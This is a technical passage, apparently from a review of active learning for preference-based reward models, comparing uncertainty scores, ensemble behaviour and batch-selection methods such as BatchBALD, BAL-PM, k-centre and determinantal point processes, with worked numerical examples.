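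The estimate is also noisy. Even if the five predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the usual estimate of their variance would have a standard error of about 70 per cent of the true value. A rule that selects the highest-scoring pairs from thousands therefore tends to pick pairs whose estimated variance is too high.

The usual remedy is to start by labeling pairs chosen without using the model's uncertainty. Half of the 40 labels in El Hasnaouy and colleagues' controller experiment were starting labels. Zhou and Biyik also fit a model to a small set of warm-up labels before active selection, although they report that their method still works without this step.

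A second remedy is to keep the ensemble members different from one another. Both *RewardUQ* and Singhal and colleagues add a training penalty that holds each member close to its own random starting weights. The members then still make different predictions where no label constrains them. This makes false agreement less likely, but the size of the remaining disagreement depends partly on the starting weights and the penalty's strength.

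*APReL* can also use a person's demonstrations of good behaviour to form its first probability distribution over reward functions, then update that distribution with preferences. Its early questions therefore depend on how good the demonstrations were.

### When ensemble members share a pretrained network

These scores seemed well suited to language models, because people take much longer to compare two texts than two short clips. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) calculated that one person working full-time would need more than four years to make 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each. They tested whether an ensemble could reduce the number of comparisons needed.

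Each reward model in their ensemble began as a copy of the same 417-million-parameter pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new, random final layer and then trained the whole network on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They also trained each copy on a different random half of the data, with double weight. At every step, the program drew 16 labelled comparisons from a set of 92,858 and revealed the human answer for one of them.

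They compared four ways of choosing that one:

- random selection;
- the pair with a predicted probability closest to one half;
- the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble;
- Thompson sampling, which picks an ensemble member at random and takes the option to which that member gives the highest reward.

None of the three active rules was significantly more accurate than random selection after 1,024 labels or after 4,096. Gleave and Irving repeated each experiment with five random seeds and also tested the models on summaries of news articles, with the same result.

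To check the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving then trained a reward model on all the human data and used it as an artificial annotator, so they knew the exact probability of every answer. The ensemble's average predictions on the human data had been reasonably well calibrated, meaning answers predicted with 70 per cent confidence were right about 70 per cent of the time. But the variance between members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Its rank correlation with the error was at most 0.36, which they equate to explaining about 13 per cent of the variation.

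Increasing the ensemble from 3 members to 42 raised the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.36, so having too few members can't have been the whole problem. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they came from one pretrained network. Fine-tuning stays close to what that network has already learned, so it needs few labels but leaves little room for the members to disagree. They suggested that the rule that chose probabilities near one half had a different problem, since some summaries are much harder to compare than others and this variation in noise can hide the differences in epistemic uncertainty.

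The experiment covered one task, and the program could choose only from existing pairs, in batches of 16. The result is strong evidence against assuming an ensemble will help, but it doesn't show that ensembles can't help with language.

Later systems often share even more of the network. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) keeps the pretrained model frozen and trains only an ensemble of small networks, called heads, which turn its internal representation of a response into a reward. Training many heads then takes little more compute than training one.

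*RewardUQ* compares such heads with three alternatives: sets of small trainable adjustments throughout the network, random dropout of parts of the representation, and a single linear head with a probability distribution over its weights. No method was best in every setting. The starting network made a large difference. Methods built on a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model, on about 26 million preference pairs, than when it was a general language model. This suggests that sharing a network can work if the network already represents what people care about.

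The evidence doesn't settle how to choose a few hundred pairs to label. The smallest training set in *RewardUQ* had about 62,000 comparisons, and the experiments measured the quality of the uncertainty estimates, not whether using them to select pairs improved a reward model. Liu and colleagues note that the usual calculations of how much a comparison will improve a reward model rely on local approximations, and that no one has fully studied how accurate these are for deep networks.

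Singhal and colleagues did test selection, also with an ensemble. For each prompt, their system generates 20 responses and each member votes for the one it scores highest. If $v_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$, the vote entropy is

$$-\sum_j v_j \log v_j$$

The system splits each batch of prompts into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group, at the threshold that best separates them. It requests external labels only for the high-entropy prompts. The first response in each of these pairs is the one that a randomly chosen ensemble member scores highest, and the second is the one whose reward difference from the first varies most across the ensemble. For the low-entropy prompts, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. These labels train the language model but not the ensemble, because the ensemble would then be training on its own predictions.

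Votes don't record how strongly each ensemble member prefers its favourite, so near-ties can produce a high vote entropy. The filter for ambiguous pairs is meant to catch these cases. With a reward model as the annotator, the system had a higher win rate against the original language model than three other methods did with the same number of annotator labels. The tests covered two small language models, with three runs each. The advantage was smallest over SEA, which also explores with an ensemble but gets an annotator label for every prompt. The comparison used up to 30,000 annotator labels and includes the benefit of the labels the system got without the annotator, so it is weak evidence about how to choose 300 pairs for people to judge.

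### Adding predicted preference to uncertainty

The scores so far aim to improve the reward model in general. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, also want the labels to concern behaviour that looks promising. Their rule samples pairs of ten-step segments from the whole replay buffer and gives each one the score

$$\bar p + s$$

where $\bar p$ is the average predicted probability that the first segment is better, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the members' predictions. The annotator gets the highest-scoring pairs, usually 12 to 50 at a time.

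The score can be higher for a pair on which the models confidently agree than for one on which they disagree. Pair X scores 0.5 and pair Y scores 0.78, but a pair for which all five models predict 0.95 scores 0.95. The score depends on the order of the segments, so pair Z scores 0.30 as listed above and 1.09 with its segments swapped. A segment can also score well just because it is compared with a very bad one, since the formula uses its chance of winning, not its reward.

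Even so, the system did well in simulation. Nabail and colleagues tested it on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 scripted labels. Its success rate, averaged over training and tasks, was 76.1 per cent. RUNE, which uses reward uncertainty to guide exploration, reached 60.8 per cent, and a version of the new system without uncertainty bonuses or special pair selection reached 62.6 per cent.

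Besides choosing pairs, the system learns to predict the effects of the robot's actions and plans movements that lead to high predicted reward or high uncertainty. These other parts make up most of the system, so an ablation, in which the researchers removed one part at a time, separates their effects better. Without the pair-selection rule, average success fell from 76.1 to 69.3 per cent. The rule helped on all ten tasks, but more than a third of the total gain came from sweeping an object into a hole, where success rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent with large standard errors.

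The rule also did better than disagreement and entropy on the difficult tasks where Nabail and colleagues compared the three. Entropy did worst on opening a door, with an average success rate of 0.1 per cent. The rule may have done better because it selects segments the reward model currently rates highly, which show the behaviours the robot is about to pursue. Hu and colleagues' work on query–policy misalignment suggests that this would help. It may also help that a pair with an expected winner is usually easy to judge, although this matters less when a script gives the labels than when a person does.

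### Directing questions at what earlier teaching missed

*Asking Smarter Questions* addresses a form of the cold-start problem in which the starting belief is confident and wrong. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee. They keep the mug upright and away from a laptop, but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot may conclude that distance from people hardly matters. Its early questions then go towards correcting that conclusion.

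The proposed method keeps mutual information as the score and changes the belief from which it is calculated:

1. The robot infers a probability distribution over the weights of the reward features from the demonstrations.
2. A diagnostic method sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those irrelevant to the task. It uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations for the neglected features and a language model's judgement for the irrelevant ones.
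3. The robot keeps its belief about the well-taught features, makes its belief about the neglected ones flat, and moves the weights of the irrelevant ones towards zero.
4. It selects the pair with the highest mutual information, updates the belief with the answer and repeats the selection.

A small calculation shows why this changes which pairs are chosen. Suppose two trajectories differ only in distance from a person, by 2 units. If five samples of that feature's weight are −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.1, all the predictions are close to 0.5 and the mutual information is only 0.004 bits. If flattening the belief changes the samples to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the predictions range from 0.12 to 0.88 and the mutual information rises to 0.25 bits. The same pair, scored with the same formula, is now one of the better questions available.

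A simulated robot arm carried a kitchen utensil in one scene and a cup of coffee in the other. Each run began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. The researchers measured the true reward of the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. The corrected belief gave results 13.0 per cent better after 5 questions, and 11.3 per cent better after 10, than the standard method, which uses the same score with the original belief. The largest difference was 30.8 per cent, after 4 questions in the utensil scene when the demonstrations had neglected both distance from the person and where the utensil was pointing.

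Another baseline kept the original belief but calculated mutual information only for the neglected features. It also learned more slowly than the method with the corrected belief, so scoring pairs on the right features was not enough while the belief about those features was still wrong.

In a study with 12 people, each participant answered ten questions per task under four conditions. The robot started from either the original or the corrected belief, and it either did or did not tell the participant which feature to focus on. The corrected belief and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the experimenters gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify them itself.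 The study also had no condition with randomly chosen questions.

Explanations have drawbacks. In the simulations with one neglected feature, results with explanations improved at first and then declined, because answers about one feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others. If the robot wrongly flags a feature that the person taught well, flattening the belief discards what the demonstrations had shown, and the robot must use some of the preference questions to learn it again.

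## Why the highest-scoring pairs are often near-duplicates

Uncertainty sampling scores each pair separately, but most projects send annotators a batch from the top of the ranking, and those pairs are often very similar. *APReL* warns that taking the top few gives a batch of "nearly-identical queries", most of which become redundant once the user has answered one.

Suppose Hopper once did a somersault and once slid along the floor, and the ensemble disagrees about which was better. Software cuts a 50-step segment starting at every step, so neighbouring segments share 49 of their 50 steps. If 20 segments show most of the somersault and 20 show most of the slide, they make 400 pairs that give the annotator practically the same comparison. The ensemble's predictions for these pairs are also similar, because a neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If one of the 400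 has the highest score in the pool, most of the others score nearly as high, and a batch of the 50 highest-scoring pairs may come entirely from this group.

This does harm mainly because the scores don't change as the batch fills up. Each score estimates what a label would add if it were the only new one, and the reward model doesn't retrain until the whole batch is labeled. One answer about the somersault might settle most of the disagreement and lower the scores of the other 399 pairs, but by then the annotators already have the rest of the batch.

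### A worked example with two features

The waste is easy to calculate when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the features are speed and height, with unknown weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Before any labels, the weights are independent and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which is the prior $N(0, I)$. Let $v$ be the difference in features between the two trajectories in a pair. A standard approximation is that each label adds $\frac14 vv^\top$ to the precision matrix, the inverse of the weights' covariance matrix:

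$$\Lambda = I + \frac14 \sum_i v_i v_i^\top$$

The labels then give $\frac12 \log_2 \det \Lambda$ bits of information about the weights. The factor of a quarter is the value of $p(1-p)$ when both answers are equally likely. $p(1-p)$ is smaller when the answer is more predictable, so the figures below overstate the information real labels would give. The formula depends on which pairs people label, but not on their answers.

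The pool has three pairs. The members of pair $A$ differ by 2 in speed, so $v = (2, 0)$. Pair $A'$ is nearly the same, with $v = (1.9, 0.1)$. The members of pair $B$ differ by 1.5 in height, so $v = (0, 1.5)$. A single label gives 0.50 bits of information if it is on $A$, 0.46 if it is on $A'$ and 0.32 if it is on $B$. With a budget of two labels, a rule that picks the highest-scoring pairs chooses $A$ and $A'$.

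| Labelled pairs | Sum of single scores (bits) | Joint information (bits) | Variance of speed weight | Variance of height weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $A'$ | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.998 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Labeling both $A$ and $A'$ gives less information than the sum of their scores, because both pairs are almost entirely about speed. The variance of the height weight stays at 0.998, so the reward model learns almost nothing about height. Labeling $A$ and $B$ gives the full sum of their scores and reduces that variance to 0.64. $B$ is therefore the better second choice, even though it has the lowest individual score.

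The difference grows with batch size. Twenty labels on copies of $A$ have individual scores that add up to 10 bits, but together they give only 2.2 bits and still no information about height. Ten labels on $A$ and ten on $B$ would give 3.1 bits.

A program can find the better batch without a separate measure of diversity. After choosing $A$, it can add that pair's term to $\Lambda$ before anyone labels the pair, then rescore the remaining pairs. The score of $A'$ falls from 0.46 to 0.27 while $B$ stays at 0.32, so the program chooses $B$ next. D-optimal design is the statistical term for choosing measurements that maximize this determinant.

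So choosing a batch by the total information it gives already favors diverse pairs. Part of the dispute between selecting by uncertainty and selecting by diversity comes from the shortcut of scoring each pair as if it were the only one.

### Scoring the whole batch at once

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, applied the same reasoning to neural networks that classify images. The mutual information score goes by the name BALD in this literature, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. Taking the images with the highest BALD scores is the same as choosing the batch with the largest sum of scores. BatchBALD replaces that sum with the information that all $b$ answers give together:

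$$I(Y_1,\dots,Y_b;\theta) = H(Y_1,\dots,Y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(Y_i \mid \theta)\right]$$

Adding the single scores counts any overlap between answers more than once, so the joint information is never larger than the sum. The two are equal when the batch contains one image.

To test the effect of duplicates, Kirsch and colleagues made a dataset with three copies of every handwritten digit, each with a little noise added. With batches of ten, selecting images by their individual scores did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD, which scores the batch jointly, still worked well. BatchBALD also helped on the original digits, where it needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 250 for individual scores. BatchBALD in batches of ten did nearly as well as choosing one image at a time.

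Finding the best batch would take far too long. There are about $3 \times 10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 pairs from a pool of 1,000, and 20 comparisons have about a million possible combinations of answers. BatchBALD instead builds the batch one item at a time, adding whichever item raises the joint information most. An item never adds more to a large batch than to a smaller part of that batch, so the finished batch is guaranteed at least 63 per cent of the best batch's score. When there are too many combinations of answers to list, BatchBALD samples them.

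Joint scoring does not always avoid repeats. In the earlier example where five reward models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for a pair, the first label provides 0.26 bits, and a second label on an exact copy adds 0.18, about 70 per cent as much. For the somersault pair, where two models predict 0.95 and 0.05, the first label provides 0.71 bits and the second only 0.17. A repeat adds relatively more when each model predicts a noisy answer, because a second answer averages out some of the noise.

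Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, give an example in which BatchBALD's best batch of two is the same point twice, in a region where labels are noisy. They argue that BatchBALD conflates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Their own rule uses the covariance matrix of the points' predicted probabilities across plausible models, and picks the batch that maximises the logarithm of its determinant. If a batch contains an exact copy, the determinant is zero and the batch gets the lowest possible score. On a standard set of small photographs, the rule was more accurate than BatchBALD and much faster with batches of 10 and 50.

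Asking a noisy question twice can be useful, since the second answer adds information under the model. But the calculation assumes that the two answers are independent. A person who sees almost the same two clips a minute later may remember the first answer and repeat it, so the second label would add less information than the formula predicts.

### Drawing pairs in proportion to their scores

Importance sampling is a simpler way to avoid a batch of near-duplicates. The program draws pairs at random, with probability proportional to a score of their expected value, so even a low-scoring pair could be selected. How well this works depends on how the scores are distributed in the pool.

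Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs. Fifty are near-identical and score 0.25 each, and the other 950 score 0.01 each. The 50 near-identical pairs account for 12.5 of the pool's total score of 22, so they get about 57 per cent of the draws. The table treats the draws as independent.

| Selection rule | Share of labels going to the 50 | Expected number out of 20 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 5% | 1 |
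| Proportional to score | 57% | 11 |
| Proportional to squared score | 97% | 19 |
| Highest 20 scores | 100% | 20 |

Squaring the scores makes importance sampling almost the same as taking the top 20. Even without squaring, more than half the labels go to what is practically one question. The program has no information about which pairs are alike, so near-identical pairs get more of the labels when there are more of them. If the pool contained 100 near-identical pairs instead of 50, with 900 others, their share would rise from 57 to 74 per cent, although there would be nothing more to learn from them.

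If the scores in this pool were exactly right, labeling the top 20 pairs would give more information than a proportional draw, 1.6 bits compared with about 1.3. The 1.6 bits is the two-feature example's approximation for 20 labels on one question with a score of 0.25. This is much less than the 5 bits their scores add up to, but even the twentieth label adds 0.03 bits, three times as much as a label on one of the other 950 pairs.

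There are still two reasons to spread the labels. A score of 0.01 may be far too low, particularly when labels are few, and real pools usually contain pairs with scores in between. A different question with a score of 0.15 would already be a better choice than a third label on the 50 near-copies. Joint scoring would find that question if its score were accurate, and random draws protect against inaccurate scores.

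Adding noise to the scores before picking the highest has a similar effect to importance sampling. *BatchGFN* (2023), a paper on choosing batches of data, notes that this can make a batch more diverse and that the noisy scores approximate later scores. The scores will change as labels arrive, so the current ranking is only a rough guide to which pairs will still be worth labelling by the end of the batch.

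### Importance weighting does not restore coverage

Importance weighting has a similar name to importance sampling but happens after the labels arrive. Uneven selection gives the reward model too many examples of the high-scoring pairs, so its training loss no longer represents the pool. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each example's loss by

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N q_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs in the pool and $q_i$ is the chance of drawing pair $i$. With proportional draws from the pool above, each of the 50 has a weight of 0.088 and each of the others has a weight of 2.2.

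These simple weights are right only if the program can draw the same pair again. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for the usual case, where each labelled item leaves the pool. The weight for the $m$th of $M$ labels is

$$w_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the chance that the program would choose that item at that point. For the first of 20 labels from the pool above, this gives 0.11 for one of the 50 and 2.18 for one of the others. Under random selection, every weight is exactly 1.

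Removing the bias does not always produce a better model. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the weights clearly improved a linear regression, but they left neural networks with about 80,000 parameters roughly unchanged or slightly worse, even though they removed the bias. Active selection picks hard examples, which make the training loss too high compared with the whole pool, while overfitting makes it too low. In a flexible network trained on few labels, these two errors partly cancel, and the weights remove only the first.

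This suggests that weighting may help a reward model with a few features but not a neural network trained on a few hundred comparisons. Farquhar and colleagues do, however, recommend the weights for estimating a finished model's accuracy, because the model is no longer being trained and the two errors no longer offset each other.

Unequal weights also have a cost, because a few heavily weighted labels can dominate the result. A standard formula from survey statistics converts $n$ weighted labels into the number of equally weighted ones that would give about the same precision:

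$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2}$$

If a proportional draw gives 11 labels to the near-identical pairs and 9 to the others, the effective sample size is 9.9, so the 11 labels together count for about one. With squared scores, the weights are about 0.05 for the near-identical pairs and 32 for the others, so if 19 labels go to the near-identical pairs and 1 elsewhere, the effective sample size is only 1.1.

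The formula can also give a bad sample the highest possible effective sample size. With squared scores, there is a 55 per cent chance that all 20 labels go to the near-identical pairs. The weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 20, even though none of the other 950 pairs has a label. Weighting can't make up for those missing labels, because it only changes how much each existing label counts.

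Taking the top 20 has the same problem because no other pair can be selected. Farquhar and colleagues show that the weights cannot fully remove the bias in that case. One remedy they suggest is to pick uniformly from the pool with a small probability $\epsilon$ and follow the usual rule otherwise. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, about four of the 20 labels would go to randomly chosen pairs.

### Redundant prompts in language-model preferences

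Gleave and Irving found that selection by ensemble variance was no better than random selection for summaries of Reddit posts, and they suspected that the ensemble members were too alike. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) agree that poor uncertainty estimates were part of the problem, but add that naive use of epistemic uncertainty fills each batch with redundant pairs.

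Melo and colleagues used the same collection of 92,858 human comparisons, which covers only about 14,000 posts. The average post therefore appears in six or seven pairs, and pairs that share a post tend to get similar scores. When they selected batches of 320 pairs by each pair's individual mutual information score, only about 70 per cent of the posts in each batch were distinct. Some posts appeared in more than ten pairs in the first batch.

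Their method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for choosing unfamiliar prompts, which here are the posts that the language model has to summarise. It works as follows:

1. A frozen language model with 7 billion parameters turns each post, and each post together with a summary, into a list of numbers.
2. An ensemble of small networks learns to predict preferences from these numbers. The program uses it to calculate the mutual information $U$ for every pair in the pool.
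3. The program adds a second term that estimates how much the pair's prompt $x$ would increase the entropy of the selected prompts, meaning how widely they spread over the language model's representation.
4. It selects the pair with the highest total, updates the second term and repeats this until the batch is full. It does not recalculate $U$ until people have labelled the batch and the ensemble has retrained.

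Leaving out constants, the total score is

$$U + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right]$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt to its 13th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, so it is large for unusual posts. $n(x)$ is the number of already selected prompts within half that distance, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With the experiments' settings of $d = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the first selected neighbour lowers a pair's score by 0.01, the second by 0.005 and the third by about 0.003. Many of the thousands of candidates have nearly equal uncertainty scores, so even these small penalties can decide which of them the program selects.

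Counting neighbours only among the selected prompts would be unreliable at the start, when there are few of them. BAL-PM therefore uses the whole unlabelled pool to estimate how crowded each region is. On the Reddit data, this reduced the number of labels needed by about 20 per cent compared with using the selected prompts alone.

BAL-PM needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random selection to learn the preferences about Reddit summaries, and 68 per cent fewer on comparisons of news summaries, which were not in the training pool. With 24,000 labels, it did about as well on the Reddit data as a model trained on the whole collection. Selecting pairs by their individual mutual information scores was no better than random selection on Reddit, consistent with Gleave and Irving's result, but it did help on the news summaries.

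A larger language model did not solve the redundancy problem. With models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still saved 31 to 33 per cent on the Reddit data, and the single scores still gave no benefit. Removing either the uncertainty term or the entropy term made BAL-PM perform worse, as did replacing epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty. Melo and colleagues attribute the latter drop to noisy labels, since annotators typically agree on only 60 to 75 per cent of such comparisons.

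BAL-PM also did better than three methods that sample pairs randomly based on their mutual information scores. One of these, PowerBALD, draws each pair with probability proportional to its score raised to a power, which Melo and colleagues set to eight. With that setting, nearly every label in the pool of 1,000 pairs above would go to the 50 near-copies. Real scores are spread more evenly, but BAL-PM was still compared with a strongly concentrated form of importance sampling.

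The savings depend partly on the pool. Random selection rarely chose the same post twice within a batch, but it often returned to posts from earlier batches. BAL-PM kept selecting new posts until few were left. This advantage would be smaller in a pool with only one pair per prompt.

The BAL-PM experiment also used far more labels than a small project would. It started with 320 and added 320 at a time, so the first batch it selected would exceed many projects' entire budgets. The experiment measured how well the ensemble predicted people's answers on test data, not how well a language model trained on the resulting reward behaved. The entropy term would also need changes for robots, where many pairs may share a starting position and differ in what happens next.

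### Evidence from smaller budgets

No published experiment seems to compare importance sampling with diverse selection of trajectory pairs on the same pool with at most a few hundred labels, so the evidence is indirect.

In the closest test, a 40-label controller experiment, El Hasnaouy and colleagues compared selection by uncertainty alone with selection by uncertainty multiplied by a measure of diversity. The combination generally did better, but their program retrained after every label, so redundancy within a batch cannot explain the difference. Their uncertainty score, like entropy, favours pairs of nearly identical trajectories. Most versions of the diversity measure also lowered the scores of those pairs, so the gain may have come from avoiding comparisons that the model could learn little from. The test covered only one simulated system.

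*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* compared several ways of building batches in simulated robotics experiments. Determinantal point processes, a sampling method that favours batches of informative but dissimilar pairs, performed best. This supports choosing pairs jointly over taking the highest-scoring ones, but it doesn't show whether importance sampling would have been enough.

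Research on image classification also suggests that the best selection method depends on the labeling budget. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) argues that high and low budgets suit opposite strategies, and its method for low budgets looks for a diverse set of typical examples. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) likewise reports that methods based on covering the data can do much better than uncertainty when labels are few, but fall behind when labels are plentiful. It combines the two approaches and reports better results than either at both low and high budgets.

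These findings fit the cold-start problem, but covering the typical trajectory pairs in a pool is less certain to help than covering the typical images. An image of a dog has a fairly definite label, whereas a typical pair of trajectories may be a near-tie that gives the model little information.

### When a batch is unlikely to collapse

Near-duplicates can fill most of a batch only if there are enough of them. Three near-duplicate pairs can take up only three places in a batch of 50. The risk is greatest when a large group of similar pairs has the highest scores and the batch is small enough for that group to fill.

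Retraining after every label removes the problem of outdated scores. Kirsch and colleagues describe this as the ideal case, in which scoring pairs singly or jointly makes no difference. But retraining prevents near-duplicate picks only if a label lowers the scores of similar pairs, which does not happen when an entropy rule scores the matching hops. If retraining that often is too slow, small batches limit the waste, since a batch of five can spend at most four labels on copies of its first pair.

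Drawing a random subsample before ranking also helps, and it needs no measure of similarity. Suppose the program draws 100 pairs at random from the pool of 1,000 and then takes the 20 with the highest scores. The subsample contains about five of the 50 near-copies, so about 15 labels go to other pairs. But a single unusually informative pair has only a one-in-ten chance of being in the subsample.

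The third protection is a pool that covers different behaviours evenly. If the software had kept one segment of the somersault and one of the slide, there would have been one pair instead of 400. For language models, a limit of one pair per prompt prevents similar duplication from repeated prompts.

Removing pairs that look alike can still leave redundant pairs. One pair might compare a fast high hop with a slow high hop, and another a fast low hop with a slow low hop. The pairs share no clips, but if reward is a weighted sum of speed and height, they have the same feature difference and each label depends only on speed.

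## Spreading the labels over different kinds of pairs

Spreading labels over different kinds of pairs requires a measure of how different two pairs are, which depends on how the software represents a pair. For the two comparisons of fast and slow hops described earlier, a rule based on the distance between the videos would select both pairs for labeling, while one based on the difference within each pair would treat them as duplicates.

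### How to represent a pair

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* represents each pair by its feature difference,

$$\psi = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of a trajectory. In a simulated driving task, these are the distance to the nearest lane, the speed, the heading and the distance to another car. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\psi$ contains everything about the pair that affects the answer. The ordinary straight-line distance between two such vectors is then a reasonable measure of how much two labels would overlap.

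This measure needs features with comparable scales. If speed is in metres per second and heading is in degrees, a difference of 10 degrees counts ten times as much as a difference of one metre per second, so a batch chosen for diversity will vary mostly in heading. The order of the clips also matters. Swapping the two clips in a pair turns $\psi = (2, 0)$ into $(-2, 0)$, which makes the same comparison look like a very different one. Always putting the clip with the higher predicted reward first avoids most of these false differences.

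Neural network reward models have no such list of features. *DUO*, a 2025 selection method for simulated robots by Feng, Jiang and colleagues, uses a sequence of reward differences instead. The current reward model scores every step of both segments, and one list of scores is subtracted from the other, so a pair of 50-step segments becomes a list of 50 numbers. This list keeps the timing because it adds up the features at each moment, whereas a feature difference adds up each feature over time.

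For language models, the usual choice is an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from a text. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the inputs to the reward model's last layer as the embedding and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. The last layer only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so methods designed for feature differences also work on these embedding differences.

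Distances between raw states can be misleading. Hopper can lie on its front or its back, with its leg bent or straight, and each position has different joint angles. A rule that spread 20 labels by joint angle could use most of them on different ways of lying on the floor, all equally bad. Feng and colleagues avoid state distances because many trajectories that look different have similar value, so the labels would go to a wide variety of bad behaviour.

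Reward differences have the opposite weakness, because they depend on what the model has already learned. If it has not yet learned that height matters, a pair that differs only in height produces a sequence of differences close to zero, and so does a pair of identical clips. A clustering rule would put both pairs in the same group and might select only the identical clips for labelling. Moving the same stumble ten steps later in a segment also changes the sequence, although the new pair may add no useful information. A quick way to test any distance measure is to watch a few pairs beside their nearest neighbours and judge whether labelling one would make labelling the other unnecessary.

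### Covering, clustering and eliminating

Most methods for robots score the whole pool for informativeness, keep a shortlist of the highest-scoring pairs and look for variety only within it. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* shortlists 200 of 500,000 pairs to choose a batch of ten. The shortlist has to be larger than the largest group of near-duplicates. If the 400 versions of the somersault comparison described earlier had the highest scores, they would fill all 200 places, and no later step could restore the variety. Removing overlapping segments first, or drawing a random subsample, prevents this.

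Greedy k-centre selection aims to leave no pair far from a labelled one:

1. Start with the pairs that already have labels, or with the highest-scoring pair if there are none.
2. For every other pair, find the distance to the nearest selected pair.
3. Select the pair for which this distance is largest, and repeat until the batch is full.

Core-set selection in image classification uses this rule, and B-Pref, a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, includes a version of it. The rule's weakness is that the pair farthest from those already labeled is often just an outlier.

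Clustering instead divides the pairs into groups and selects one from each. k-means finds the average position of each of $k$ groups, but there may be no pair of trajectories at that position, so the software can take the nearest real pair. It can also use k-medoids, where the centre of each group must be a real pair, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in the group. A variation called boundary medoids first discards every pair inside the convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that contains all the points, and then clusters the pairs on its surface. This pushes the selected pairs further apart. *APReL* notes that boundary medoids works only if each pair is a point in ordinary Euclidean space.

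Successive elimination starts with the shortlist, finds the two pairs closest to each other, and removes the one with the lower score. It repeats this until the shortlist is down to the batch size.

A small example shows how these rules differ. Each pair's score is an estimate of what its label would add. The last pair scores low because almost anyone would prefer a good hop to a bad fall.

| Pair | Difference in speed | Difference in height | Score |
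|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| Speed 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Speed 3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Height 1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Height 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Height 3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Hop or fall | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.05 |

For a batch of three, choosing the highest scores selects the three speed pairs. Greedy k-centre starts with speed 1, then adds the hop-and-fall pair and height 1. k-medoids picks speed 2, height 2 and the hop-and-fall pair, which forms a group of its own. Successive elimination removes speed 2, height 3, height 2 and speed 3, in that order, leaving speed 1, height 1 and the hop-and-fall pair. All three methods spread the labels over speed and height, but each wastes one on the hop-and-fall pair, whose answer is obvious. Shortlisting the six highest-scoring pairs first would have removed it.

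### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process uses both score and similarity at every step. It is a probability distribution over whole batches, and it gives more probability to batches whose members have high scores and differ from one another. If $q_i$ is the score of pair $i$, the software fills a matrix with the entries

$$L_{ij} = q_i S_{ij} q_j, \qquad S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

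The similarity $S_{ij}$ is 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the rows and columns that belong to it. For a batch of two, this determinant is

$$q_i^2 q_j^2 \left(1 - S_{ij}^2\right)$$

Suppose three pairs have scores of 1.0, 0.95 and 0.7. The first two have a similarity of 0.98, and the first and third have a similarity of 0. The two highest-scoring pairs give $1.0^2 \times 0.95^2 \times (1 - 0.98^2)$, or about 0.036. The first and third give $1.0^2 \times 0.7^2 = 0.49$. The batch with the third pair is almost 14 times as probable as the batch with the second, although the third pair's score is much lower.

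The result depends on $\sigma$, which sets how far apart two pairs must be before they stop counting as copies. A similarity of 0.98 corresponds to a distance of about $0.2\sigma$. If the distance were above about $0.9\sigma$, the similarity would be below 0.68 and the method would choose the pair with a score of 0.95. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* sets $\sigma$ without any labels. It uses the expected distance between the two closest points when as many points as there are places in the batch are scattered at random over a feature space scaled from 0 to 1. Raising the scores to a power before filling the matrix gives them more weight. In the example, the power would have to exceed 5.3 for the method to choose the near-copy.

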